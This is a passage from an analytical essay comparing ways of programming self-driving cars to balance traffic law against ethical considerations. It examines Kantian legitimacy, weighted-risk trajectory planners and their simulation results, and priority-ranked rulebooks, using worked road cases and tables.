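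He points out that leaving the matter unregulated is also a choice, because manufacturers would then decide. A rule against changing course would let larger groups die, and choosing at random would kill more people overall than protecting the larger group. Legislators have to justify whichever policy they adopt, including having none.

A 2022 German decree forbids manufacturers of self-driving cars from giving people outside the car less protection than its occupants. EU rules from the same year do the same and also ban weighting lives by personal characteristics. Neither clearly settles whether a car may steer towards a smaller group to save a larger one.

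Wright would accept any properly made and rationally justified answer to that question, but Kirchmair leans towards protecting the larger group. He argues that road users don't know before a crash which group they will be in, so they all have a reason to want fewer deaths overall. Programming a car also differs from deciding to kill a particular person, because crashes usually involve probabilities rather than certain deaths.

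This argument offers an answer to someone who complains of being sacrificed, since she benefited from the rule until the crash. But the rule may not benefit everyone equally. Motorcyclists mostly ride alone, so a rule favouring larger groups would tend to favour bus passengers over them. A legislature could compensate, for example by giving vulnerable road users extra protection, but then it would no longer simply be minimising deaths. Germany's ethics commission considered a similar argument on the condition that the programming reduced everyone's risk equally, and still refused to conclude that one person may be sacrificed to save several.

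### Unjust laws and defective legislatures

The priority of right applies only to legitimate law. Wright says that a law's moral authority depends on its form, including its universality and consistency, and to some degree on whether it respects freedom and equality. In *The Principles of Political Right*, Kant bases the civil state on each person's liberty as a human being, equality as a subject and "self-dependency" as a citizen. He also tests a law by asking whether a whole people could possibly agree to it, and thinks they could not agree to a hereditary ruling class. A law requiring cars to spare the rich before the poor would presumably fail the same test, and a rightful machine would not have to obey it.

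A law that abolished drivers' duty of care to anyone outside a marked crossing is harder to assess. It would apply to rich and poor alike. People might accept some extra risk for faster traffic, but it is hard to see how they could agree to let a car hit them when it could safely go around them.

Someone also has to decide whether a law fails the test. If the manufacturer decides, the framework depends on private judgement again. If only courts and legislatures may decide, the car has to obey an unjust law until they correct it. Kant is closer to the second answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as defending the state's authority to determine particular laws, with public criticism as the way to reform them. This position is reasonable in Case C, where obeying the law causes a delay, but much less so where obeying it causes a death. A manufacturer could perhaps disobey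 only when a law's injustice is beyond reasonable dispute, because the priority of right exists to settle reasonable disputes.

Kant's own standard for a legislature is also defective. He denied servants the vote because they lacked self-dependency, meaning they were not their own masters, and he excluded women as well. Modern Kantians can drop these exclusions, but children and most foreign residents still can't vote on the traffic rules that govern their safety. The test of whether everyone could possibly agree to a law protects them from the worst laws but not from ordinary neglect.

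### Judgement and ordinary driving

Wright expects duties of right to be easier to program because they require "considerably less moral judgment" in particular cases. She contrasts the general duty to help others with a Minnesota law on helping at the scene of an accident. But that law requires "reasonable assistance", which takes judgment to apply, as do "reasonable and prudent" and the duty of care. Her analysis of Driver also depends on such a term. The case is a conflict between legal duties only because the duty to drive safely is interpreted to include avoiding the people ahead.

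A different advantage of public law is that courts, unlike a company's ethics panel, are entitled to decide what "reasonable" means for everyone. Until a court rules, though, the company has to interpret the law itself.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argues that trolley cases need a political answer, not the moral one they seem to call for, and that mundane driving raises ethical problems of its own. Wright has a political answer to the trolley cases but says little about mundane driving. Suppose the law lets a car leave a cyclist between 1.5 and 2.5 metres of room. If the cyclist has a right to more than the minimum, legislators ought to define that right. If she doesn't, the extra room is a matter of virtue, and nobody may force the company to provide it.

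Virtue may nevertheless demand more of a company than of a driver. Schmidt explains that wide duties govern the principles people act on rather than their individual acts. A driver who once passes a cyclist at the legal minimum distance may still care about other people's safety, but a company that programs every car to pass that closely, even when leaving more room would have no drawback, is acting on a principle of indifference to their safety.

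## Weighing legal and ethical reasons on one scale

On Kant's view, no gain in welfare can justify overriding a right that public law has settled. Frameworks that weigh reasons can allow this. They give each consideration a number, including obedience to the traffic code, add up the numbers for each possible path, and choose the path with the best total. This treats legal and ethical reasons as the same kind of reason, though their weights can differ.

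### Traffic law as a constraint or a cost

In their chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, a collection on automated driving, Gerdes and Thornton ask whether to treat traffic laws as a constraint or a cost. A constraint would be simple to add. The car would obey traffic law unless doing so conflicted with the higher-ranking rules against collisions.

Gerdes and Thornton doubt that human drivers treat traffic law this way. Google's self-driving cars at first had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop, and human drivers kept rolling through. Most drivers don't expect a ticket for going a few miles per hour over the limit. Drivers also cross into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked vehicle, as in Case C, and use the shoulder to get around a car waiting to turn left. Gerdes and Thornton infer that traffic law adds costs, such as the risk of a fine, and that drivers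 balance these against saving time.

This describes drivers convincingly, but engineers should not necessarily program a car the same way. A driver who speeds because a ticket is unlikely resembles Holmes's "bad man", and a fleet programmed on the same basis would obey each rule only as far as the police enforced it. Gerdes and Thornton concede in *Autonomes Fahren* that the idea of a car programmed to bend traffic laws systematically is "somewhat unsettling". However, programmers need not set a planner's cost for breaking a rule equal to the expected fine. They could try to base it on how much obeying the rule matters.

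### Five principles for distributing risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that weighs the risks to everyone on the road. It generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each imposes on each road user. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky, and valid. It then gives every path in the best available level a penalty score and chooses the path with the lowest score.

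Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the chance of serious injury in US crash records, given the masses, speeds, angle and area of impact. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate harm formula because no vehicle protects them. The model does not include property damage or personal characteristics such as age.

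Five principles guide the choice of path:

- Overall risk: the planner counts the average risk across all road users as a cost.
- Equality: it counts the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- Priority for the worst-off: it counts the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- Responsibility: it deducts part of the risk to people who are responsible for that risk.
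- Maximum acceptable risk: it rejects any path above a set limit unless every path exceeds it.

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation on the planner, combines the first four in one formula:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

J_B, J_E, J_M and J_R are the terms for overall risk, equality, the worst-off and responsibility. The w's are weights, and n is the number of road users. The planner adds costs for comfort and lost time if a valid path exists; otherwise, it uses only the risk cost.

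Geisslinger combines several principles because each gives strange results alone. A car that only minimised overall risk would expose one person to a 50% chance of the worst possible harm to spare two people a 50% chance of somewhat lesser harm. One that considered only equality would choose certain, maximum harm for two people over a 10% chance of slight harm for one.

The law affects the planner's decisions mainly through the responsibility term. For each road user, the planner calculates a "reachable set", the area that person could physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's reachable set, the cyclist could get there only by breaking a rule, so the planner treats the cyclist as responsible for avoiding it. It then gives the cyclist a responsibility value r, from 0 to just under 1, and counts only the fraction 1 − r of the cyclist's risk in the overall-risk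 term. Keeping r below 1 ensures that endangering a rule-breaker never counts in a plan's favor.

Suppose that in Case B the self-driving car is empty, braking imposes a risk of 0.03 on the pedestrian, and swerving imposes a risk of 0.02 on the oncoming driver. The car swerves if only overall risk counts. If the pedestrian stepped out illegally and r is 0.5, her risk counts as only 0.015, so the car brakes. German law on defensive necessity also treats people who helped to cause a danger less favourably, but it doesn't express their fault as a percentage.

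Geisslinger and colleagues leave the values of r to future research, and these values will be hard to choose. They acknowledge that the software may not be able to distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness from one who is running for her life. Different parts of the law also point to different values. A pedestrian who steps out may be at fault under the traffic code, but the Dutch Article 185 usually still makes the car's owner liable for her injuries.

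This use of the law also barely covers the car's own duty to obey it. In the simulations, the cost function had terms for risk, speed and distance from the planned route, but none for crossing a solid line. To cover Cases A and C, programmers would have to add such a term and choose its weight.

### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were deliberately dangerous. The combined planner used weights of 0.53 for overall risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. A selfish planner considered only the risk to the self-driving car, and a baseline planner ignored risk. The table shows the total harm from all simulated crashes. Its third column is Geisslinger's total for everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

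| Planner | Self-driving car | Vulnerable road users | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Overall risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The combined planner caused less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish planner did, while harm to the self-driving car rose by about 6%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable people to the car. But harm to other road users, mainly people in other vehicles, rose by twice as much as harm to the car. Gerdes and Thornton had warned that a car that estimates injuries might aim for sturdier vehicles and so penalise people who bought them for their safety.

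The combined planner also did no better overall than the one that only minimised overall risk. The differences are small and may be due to chance, since there were few crashes.

The limit on acceptable risk made a larger difference. Setting it at one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. In a separate demonstration, the car came up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtook the scooter because the penalty for driving slowly outweighed the risk. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind.

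Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle in these scenarios because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the car alone had to avoid every collision. The results don't show what happens when the car weighs legal responsibility.

### Scoring paths against human reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, give obedience to the law its own score. They start from the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people it affects. Their score for a path T is:

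S(T) = B(w) · Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_b α_ib F_ib(T)

F_ib measures from 0 to 1 how well the path satisfies reason b of person i. The α's weight each person's own reasons, and the w's weight the people. B(w) reduces the score when the people's weights are unequal and makes it zero when anyone's weight is zero, which may discourage designers from ignoring someone. But B(w) is the same for every path, so it cannot change which path scores highest under a given set of nonzero weights.

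In the example, a cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a no-overtaking road like the one in the expert interviews, and the oncoming lane is empty. A policymaker cares about staying in the lane, a driver about time, and the cyclist about safety and comfort. Each of the three people has a weight of one third. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Overtaking with a small gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest, though small changes in the weights can alter the choice.

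The scoring functions largely explain this result. The policymaker's score falls by a factor of e^(−0.2) for each unit of distance over the centre line. If the unit is a metre, a car two metres into the oncoming lane still scores 0.67 for obeying the law. The driver's score falls much faster. If the driver has ten seconds of patience, as the same researchers assume elsewhere, it drops to 0.14 after 20 seconds behind the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues accept that the police may treat compliance as all or nothing. The policymaker's score measures only lane-keeping, so a pass close enough to break a rule on passing distance could still score higher on legal compliance than a wider one.

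The researchers present the score as a way to evaluate a planner's choices, not as an endorsement of breaking the law. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses similar scores to decide when a car should replan. When any score falls below 0.7, the planner looks for a new path and may temporarily lower the penalty for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit. In the simulation, nobody was in danger, but the driver's impatience brought the driver's score below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then lowered the penalty, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds instead of 35.

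### Learning the values from people

Programmers could also train a planner on people's judgments instead of writing the scoring functions by hand. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this for 200 scenarios in which braking cannot prevent a collision, so the car must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Their reward is:

R_total = 0.3 R_base + 0.7 R_learned + λ R_explicit

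R_base covers safety, and R_learned predicts which behaviour human raters would prefer. R_explicit contains a utilitarian or Kantian penalty, but the penalty's weight, λ, was zero by default. The researchers call the safety rules in R_base "hard" constraints, but R_base is a weighted term in a sum, so other terms can outweigh it.

They measured the trained system against two sets of correct answers. The utilitarian answer was whichever action hit the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course, so the system only had to learn to give the same answer every time. The researchers treat this as a check that the training worked. The rule is also a crude version of Kant's ethics, because in Case A it would have the car hit the pedestrian even when the lane beside the car is empty, which Wright's account doesn't require.

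With human feedback, the system gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers trained it directly on a reward without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people and that the system accurately learned this preference.

The evidence for this is weak. Only two raters gave feedback, both from a college population. The system trained on their feedback also never swerved left, although that was the correct utilitarian answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice would hardly explain this, so the training may be part of the problem. The reward also has no term for traffic law, so the experiment can't show how people weigh legal duties against ethical ones.

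### Why one cost for the centre line may not be enough

Choosing a weight for the law is difficult even in a very simple planner. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 10 to striking a person, 0.01 to each second of delay and w to crossing the centre line. In Case A, braking in the lane leaves a 5% chance of striking the pedestrian, and crossing the line removes it. Braking has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the car crosses only if w is below 0.5. In Case C, the van stays for 120 seconds and waiting has a penalty of 120 × 0.01 = 1.2, so the car waits only if w is above 1.2. No value of w makes the car both cross in Case A and wait in Case C.

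Raising the weight against striking a person to 1,000 fixes this, but the problem returns if the chance of striking the pedestrian is only 0.1%.

| Cost of striking a person | Chance of striking the pedestrian | Car crosses in Case A if | Car waits in Case C if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | w < 0.5 | w > 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5% | w < 50 | w > 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | w < 1 | w > 1.2 |

A suitable w exists only if the expected cost of striking the pedestrian exceeds the cost of the delay. However high the programmers set the cost of striking a person, this condition fails if the chance of a collision is small enough or the delay is long enough.

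Gerdes and Thornton also point out that when some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others, the optimisation can produce rapidly changing or extreme manoeuvres. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. In a car, a faint and probably false detection of a pedestrian could similarly outweigh every other consideration.

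The example is a weaker objection to weighing than it may seem. Its first set of costs makes striking a person no worse than about 17 minutes of delay, which is absurd. Even a collision cost of 1,000 equals only 28 hours of delay. If the pedestrian would die and her death counted as 40 years of delay, the cost would be about 12.6 million, and the conflict would arise only when the chance of striking her was below about one in ten million. At that chance, it is not obvious that the car should cross the line. Weights make the trade-off visible, so critics can calculate the trade-off a planner makes and object to it. A constraint against hitting pedestrians also needs a threshold for the probability of a collision, but it doesn't show how much delay that threshold is worth.

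It is also debatable whether the car should wait behind the van no matter how long the delay is. If w is 1.3, the car waits for a van that will leave after two minutes but goes round one that will stay all afternoon. Many people would find this sensible, even if the code has no such exception.

Programmers could also avoid the conflict by making the planner look only ten seconds ahead. The penalty for waiting is then just 0.1, so in the original example any w between 0.1 and 0.5 gives both answers. But unless that penalty builds up, the car will wait behind an abandoned van forever. Alternatively, programmers could set w low when somebody is in danger and high otherwise. This works, but the decision then depends mostly on the distinction between danger and delay, and the weights are only a way to implement it.

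Geisslinger's limit on acceptable risk also helps. If braking in Case A exceeds the limit and crossing doesn't, the planner must cross, whatever w is. When both options are within the limit, as they can be in Case C, the weights decide, and w can be high enough to make the car wait. The planner handles the example because it combines weighing with a limit that has a form of strict priority over delay and the penalty for crossing.

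### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger's weights came from an online survey with 247 usable responses. Participants answered nine questions, each a choice between two ways of distributing probabilities and harms between two people. For 80.6% of participants, some combination of the three weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people answered at random, so the formula seems to capture something about how people think. But most participants were young men, and a large majority were German. Geisslinger averaged their weights and acknowledges that the average is a compromise rather than a consensus. The questions also didn't mention traffic law, so a programmer can't use the answers to set the penalty for crossing a solid line.

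*Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) discusses whether users should choose the settings themselves. One proposal is an "ethical knob" that passengers could turn between altruism and egoism, with egoists paying higher insurance premiums. Others argue that society would be better off with one mandatory setting. The problem with the knob is that a passenger who turned it towards egoism would increase the risk to a cyclist who had no say. A knob for legal compliance would be even stranger, because it would let passengers decide how far the law applied to them.

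Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to the published version of the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Suryana and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo criticise the planner's lack of transparency about how it selects principles, how it resolves conflicts, and how its decisions fit legal and social expectations. Hölzer reports that they insist in their book that the public must make such decisions "like it or not".

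Defenders of weighing can reply that every planner needs priorities, and that published numbers are easier to debate than priorities hidden in code. If a legislature set the numbers, as Reed and colleagues propose for their ethical goal functions, the objection about authority would be much weaker. But the numbers, such as a weight of 0.35 for the worst-off, would still need a justification.

### Whether convenience can outweigh the law

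Another objection is that convenience can't outweigh a traffic rule. A driver who pays a parking fee has bought the use of a space and done nothing wrong, but paying a fine doesn't make it acceptable to have broken the rule. A planner that gives crossing the line a numerical weight treats the ban like a fee, even if the weight is high. If some legal rules work as exclusionary reasons, as Raz thought, delay may not count at all as a reason for crossing the line.

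Gerdes and Thornton could answer that the law often expects people to weigh competing reasons, as when they choose a "reasonable and prudent" following distance or plead necessity. But the law also limits which reasons count. The necessity defence, for example, doesn't cover someone who broke a law only to avoid a delay. A planner that combines all reasons into one sum has no such limit unless programmers add it.

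The principles that Gerdes later developed with D'Amato and colleagues include one, because they forbid breaking an explicit traffic rule to save time.

Weighing is easier to defend where the law leaves a choice. If a car may lawfully leave a cyclist a gap of anything from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, the planner can balance the cyclist's risk against the risk from oncoming traffic without treating the law as something to be traded off. The weights still need a justification, but the planner cannot choose a gap below 1.5 metres, however much time that would save.

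## Ranking legal and ethical rules by priority

In a ranking, unlike a weighted sum, a lower consideration can never outweigh a higher one. If the ban on crossing a solid line ranks above avoiding delay, no delay can justify crossing it. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed this idea for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They wanted one specification that could cover traffic law, ethics and local driving culture and be precise enough for governments to adopt as regulation.

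### How a rulebook compares outcomes

A rule here is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it. The outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road, not just the self-driving car's. A score of 0 means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations.

How a rule scores violations matters most when the car has to break it. If a speed-limit rule gives every speeding car a score of 1, a car that must exceed the limit scores no better for exceeding it only briefly. Censi and colleagues would instead score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For a collision with a person, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting somebody still slows down as much as it can.

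A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities among them. One rule may outrank another, two may have equal rank, or the rulebook may leave their order open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if this condition holds:

For every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

So x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a higher-ranked one. When all the rules are ranked in a single order, the comparison works like alphabetical order, and the result depends on the highest-ranked rule on which x and y differ.

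Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle and can take four paths. On path a, the car stays blocked behind the obstacle. On path b, it squeezes past within its lane, and on paths c and d, it crosses the lane boundary.

| Path | Blockage | Too close to obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second shortest |
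| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second longest |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

Blockage has the highest priority and length the lowest. Clearance and lane keeping rank between them, with neither above the other. Path b is longer than a but does better on blockage, so b beats a. Path c also does better than a on blockage, so it beats a even though it is longer and crosses the boundary. Paths c and d differ only in length, and c is shorter, so c beats d.

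Paths b and c are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Path b does worse on clearance, and the two paths tie on blockage, the only rule ranked above clearance. Path c does worse on lane keeping, and the paths also tie on the only rule ranked above that. The same reasoning makes b and d incomparable, even though b is shorter than both c and d.

Censi and colleagues regard this gap as useful, because a specification can leave open whatever its writers don't care about. A car still has to pick one path, so developers add priorities until every choice is settled. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes b the best path, while the reverse ranking makes c the best.

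### The three road cases

In Case A, a rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a real Waymo that seems to have followed the same priorities. When a scooter rider fell in front of it, it swerved into the next lane, almost into oncoming traffic.

In Case C, the van leaves no room for a path like b. Under the example's priorities, the car passes the van because blockage outranks lane keeping. If a legislature insists that the solid line outranks blockage, the car waits. Neither ranking depends on how long the van stays. Programmers could split the rule about delay in two, ranking delays beyond ten minutes above the solid-line rule and shorter ones below it. The car would then go round an abandoned van, but somebody would have to decide that ten minutes of delay justifies crossing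 the line, which is the kind of judgement that ranking was supposed to avoid.

The outcome in Case B depends on how the rulebook treats collisions. Censi and colleagues consider a similar choice, between hitting an obstacle ahead and hitting an oncoming vehicle. They split the rule against collisions in two, and avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause. The car then stays in its lane, because it would be at fault for hitting the oncoming vehicle.

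They tested both versions in nuTonomy's planner. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moved slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 13 metres to stop. With a single rule for all collisions, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the swerve gave it more distance to brake. With the fault-based ranking, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

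A third option is to rank collisions by who gets hit. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a rulebook from the self-driving company Motional that ranks avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users above avoiding collisions with vehicles. In Case B, a car following this rulebook would swerve into the oncoming vehicle. The table compares simplified versions of these rulebooks, assuming that nobody is at risk in Case C.

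| Priorities, highest first | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision, line, delay | Cross | Choose the milder collision | Wait |
| Collision at fault, other collision, line, delay | Cross | Brake in lane | Wait |
| Hitting a pedestrian, hitting a vehicle, line, delay | Cross | Swerve | Wait |
| Any collision, delay, line | Cross | Choose the milder collision | Pass |

Case B resembles a real crash described in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026). In Romania, a Tesla hit an oncoming car after leaving its lane to avoid someone who had fallen in front of it. The second and third rankings in the table both come from papers that Wongpiromsarn co-wrote. The second would have kept the Tesla in its lane, and the third would have made it swerve.

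### Whether fault is an ethical priority

Lawlor's idea of safe spaces offers a moral defence of the fault-based ranking, and the duty-of-care hierarchy of D'Amato and colleagues gives the same result in Case B. But Censi and colleagues don't give a moral argument for the ranking. They call their example "liability-aware" and say only that developers may be interested in an outcome where the car is not at fault.

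The ranking is also too crude to reflect what people owe each other. Any collision that is the car's fault, however slight, counts as worse than any collision somebody else causes. The car would therefore stay in its lane and let the pedestrian die rather than swerve and break the oncoming car's mirror. Nor does the ranking reliably protect the company. In the Netherlands, the owner usually has to pay for a pedestrian's injuries regardless of fault, so breaking the mirror would be much cheaper.

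"At fault" is also a legal conclusion, which a planner can't measure the way it measures speed. German law would probably justify breaking the mirror to save a life, in which case the car is arguably not at fault for that collision. Programmers therefore need to know how the law resolves Case B before they can score the two collisions, and once they know that, the ranking adds very little.

A more defensible rulebook would put injuries to people above damage to property and use fault only to rank injuries. The car could then break the mirror but not cause a head-on crash. But swerving close to another car always carries some chance of injuring its driver. If the ranking is strict, a tiny chance of an injury that would be the car's fault outweighs the near-certain death of the pedestrian.

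### Adapting a rulebook to a country's law

Censi and colleagues propose a base rulebook that contains what different legal systems share, which developers then adapt to each country. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* likewise describes a rulebook that can vary from country to country. Three operations make a rulebook more specific without reversing any preference it already contains:

- Priority refinement adds an order between two rules that had none, as when developers rank clearance against lane keeping.
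- Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
- Augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Aggregation lets a rulebook include weighing as a special case. For example, programmers can weigh comfort against travel time within one rank while keeping both below safety.

Censi and colleagues prove that all three operations preserve existing preferences. If the base rulebook prefers swerving around a pedestrian to hitting her, every national version made with these operations will too. This guarantee is valuable to regulators, but augmentation makes it hard to add new laws. Suppose the base rulebook ranks collisions first and delay second, and a country wants to add a ban on passing stopped school buses. The ban would hardly ever affect what the car does if it ranked below delay, but ranking it above delay would reverse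 the base rulebook's preference for passing the bus and break the guarantee.

Developers can add rules in order of importance. An international body could set the rules on human safety, each country could add its traffic code below them, and manufacturers could add rules on comfort last. This order works only if no national law needs to rank above an international rule.

Some legal differences change how a rule scores an action, not the rule's priority. Where the traffic code lets drivers cross a solid line to pass an obstruction, the line rule should score such a crossing as 0. The three operations don't include changing a rule's scoring function, and such a change can reverse earlier preferences. So when a car in Case C enters a country with this exception, its software needs a different rule, not just a more detailed ranking.

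### Comparing a rulebook with human judgement

Helou and colleagues tested how well Motional's rulebook matched people's opinions. They created 92 traffic scenarios and 576 simulated drives through them. Annotators watched pairs of videos of a car driving through the same scenario in two ways and chose the more reasonable drive. They were recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. Sixty-five annotators compared 1,682 pairs and made 40,560 judgements.

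Experts had written the rulebook's 14 rules and their priorities without seeing these data. The researchers combined the annotators' judgements into a score for each drive and treated the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the right answer. The rulebook could not compare 118 of the pairs, mostly because the drives came too close to vehicles on different sides and the rulebook did not rank one side above another. It agreed with the combined judgement on 78.9% of the rest, where guessing would give 50%. The median annotator agreed with the combined judgement 84.1% of the time. A random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, reached 82.3% after training on the same kind of data.

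The rulebook was therefore only slightly less accurate than a model that is much harder to explain. It was also more dependable about safety. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one option and a vehicle in the other, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook gave the same ranking, but the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better.

In another pair of videos, the car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right in one and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. The rulebook places driving on the correct side above clearance, so the close pass ranked higher under strict priority, but all 14 annotators chose the other video. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-ranking rule if it falls below a threshold learned from data.

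The study gives limited support to rulebooks as a description of what people consider reasonable. Its videos included no cyclists, traffic lights or stop signs, the other road users never reacted to the car, and it wasn't always clear whether a collision had happened. The annotators also judged reasonableness rather than legality, so their 14 votes don't show that the law should allow the car to stray onto the wrong side of the road.

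People's agreement with a rulebook also depends on its scoring functions. For their 19-rule benchmark, Chang and colleagues compared two ways to score clearance from other vehicles: using only the closest moment of the drive, or adding up every moment when the car is too close. The first method gives a better score to a drive with many slightly close passes than to a drive with one very close pass. The second can do the opposite, even if the ranking of the rules stays the same.

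### Strict priority under uncertainty

The original rulebooks rank outcomes, but a car has to choose a path before the outcome is known. Suppose the planner ranks paths by expected violation, and crossing a solid line by 30 centimetres into empty road lowers the chance of hitting someone on the pavement from two in a billion to one in a billion. If harm strictly outranks traffic law, the car must cross the line. It should also drive at walking pace if that is any safer, because no amount of progress can make up for the slightest extra risk.

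In Case C, the car would choose whichever was even slightly safer, waiting or passing. The two risks will almost never be exactly equal, so the ranking of law against convenience, which was supposed to settle the case by weighing crossing the line against the delay, would almost never affect the decision.

The same problem affects minimum-violation planning more generally. When no path satisfies every rule, these planners look for the one that breaks the rules least, in order of priority. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example with two rules, in which lower scores are better. One path scores 3.005 on the higher-priority rule and 100 on the lower-priority rule, and another scores 3.006 and 2. A strict ranking chooses the first path because it is 0.001 better on the higher-priority rule, even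 though the second is far better on the other.

Their remedy is to sort each rule's scores into a few intervals and treat scores in the same interval as equal. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same violation, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as a worse one. In their main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the rules are, in order, to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane. These are the interval scores for four of the paths:

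| Path | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Leaving the lane (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass and stay out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stay in the lane without colliding | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The first path wins. Because each score is a small whole number, a planner can also combine the scores into a single number, as if they were digits. Weights of 32, 4 and 1 would work here, giving totals of 5, 7, 20 and 48. The two lower rules can add at most 27 to a total, so they can never outweigh a collision. With intervals, a weighted sum can therefore reproduce a strict ranking exactly.

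Ignoring any difference smaller than some margin can make preferences circular. Suppose three paths have harm scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and delays of 20, 10 and 0 seconds, and the planner ignores differences in harm below 1. The second path beats the first because it is faster, and the third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because its harm score is 1.2 lower. Grouping scores into fixed intervals avoids this circularity, although a tiny difference can still determine the choice if two scores fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

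Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold instead. The rule's score is the amount by which the risk exceeds the threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. In the example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Some of them may step out, and slowing down makes this more likely because they think the car is giving way. The measure of harm is the square of the car's speed on impact.

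| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone steps out | Harm if someone does | Expected harm | Other rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Avoiding collisions ranks first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort last. With a threshold of zero for every rule, the car brakes to a stop whenever it meets such a group. With a threshold of 0.23 for expected harm, it keeps going at full speed, because that breaks no other rule. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 0.22, the car brakes to a stop again. Slowing gently, which many careful drivers might do, has the highest expected harm. It is the best option if the planner considers only the worst possible outcome and sets the threshold for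 harm between 175 and 225.

Thresholds solve the problem of negligible risks but create others. Below the threshold, the rule treats all risks as equal, so a planner could multiply a cyclist's risk by ten to make the ride slightly smoother. Small risks also add up. A car that passes a thousand groups of pedestrians with a 0.1% chance of hitting someone each time will hit one person on average, even if every pass is within the threshold.

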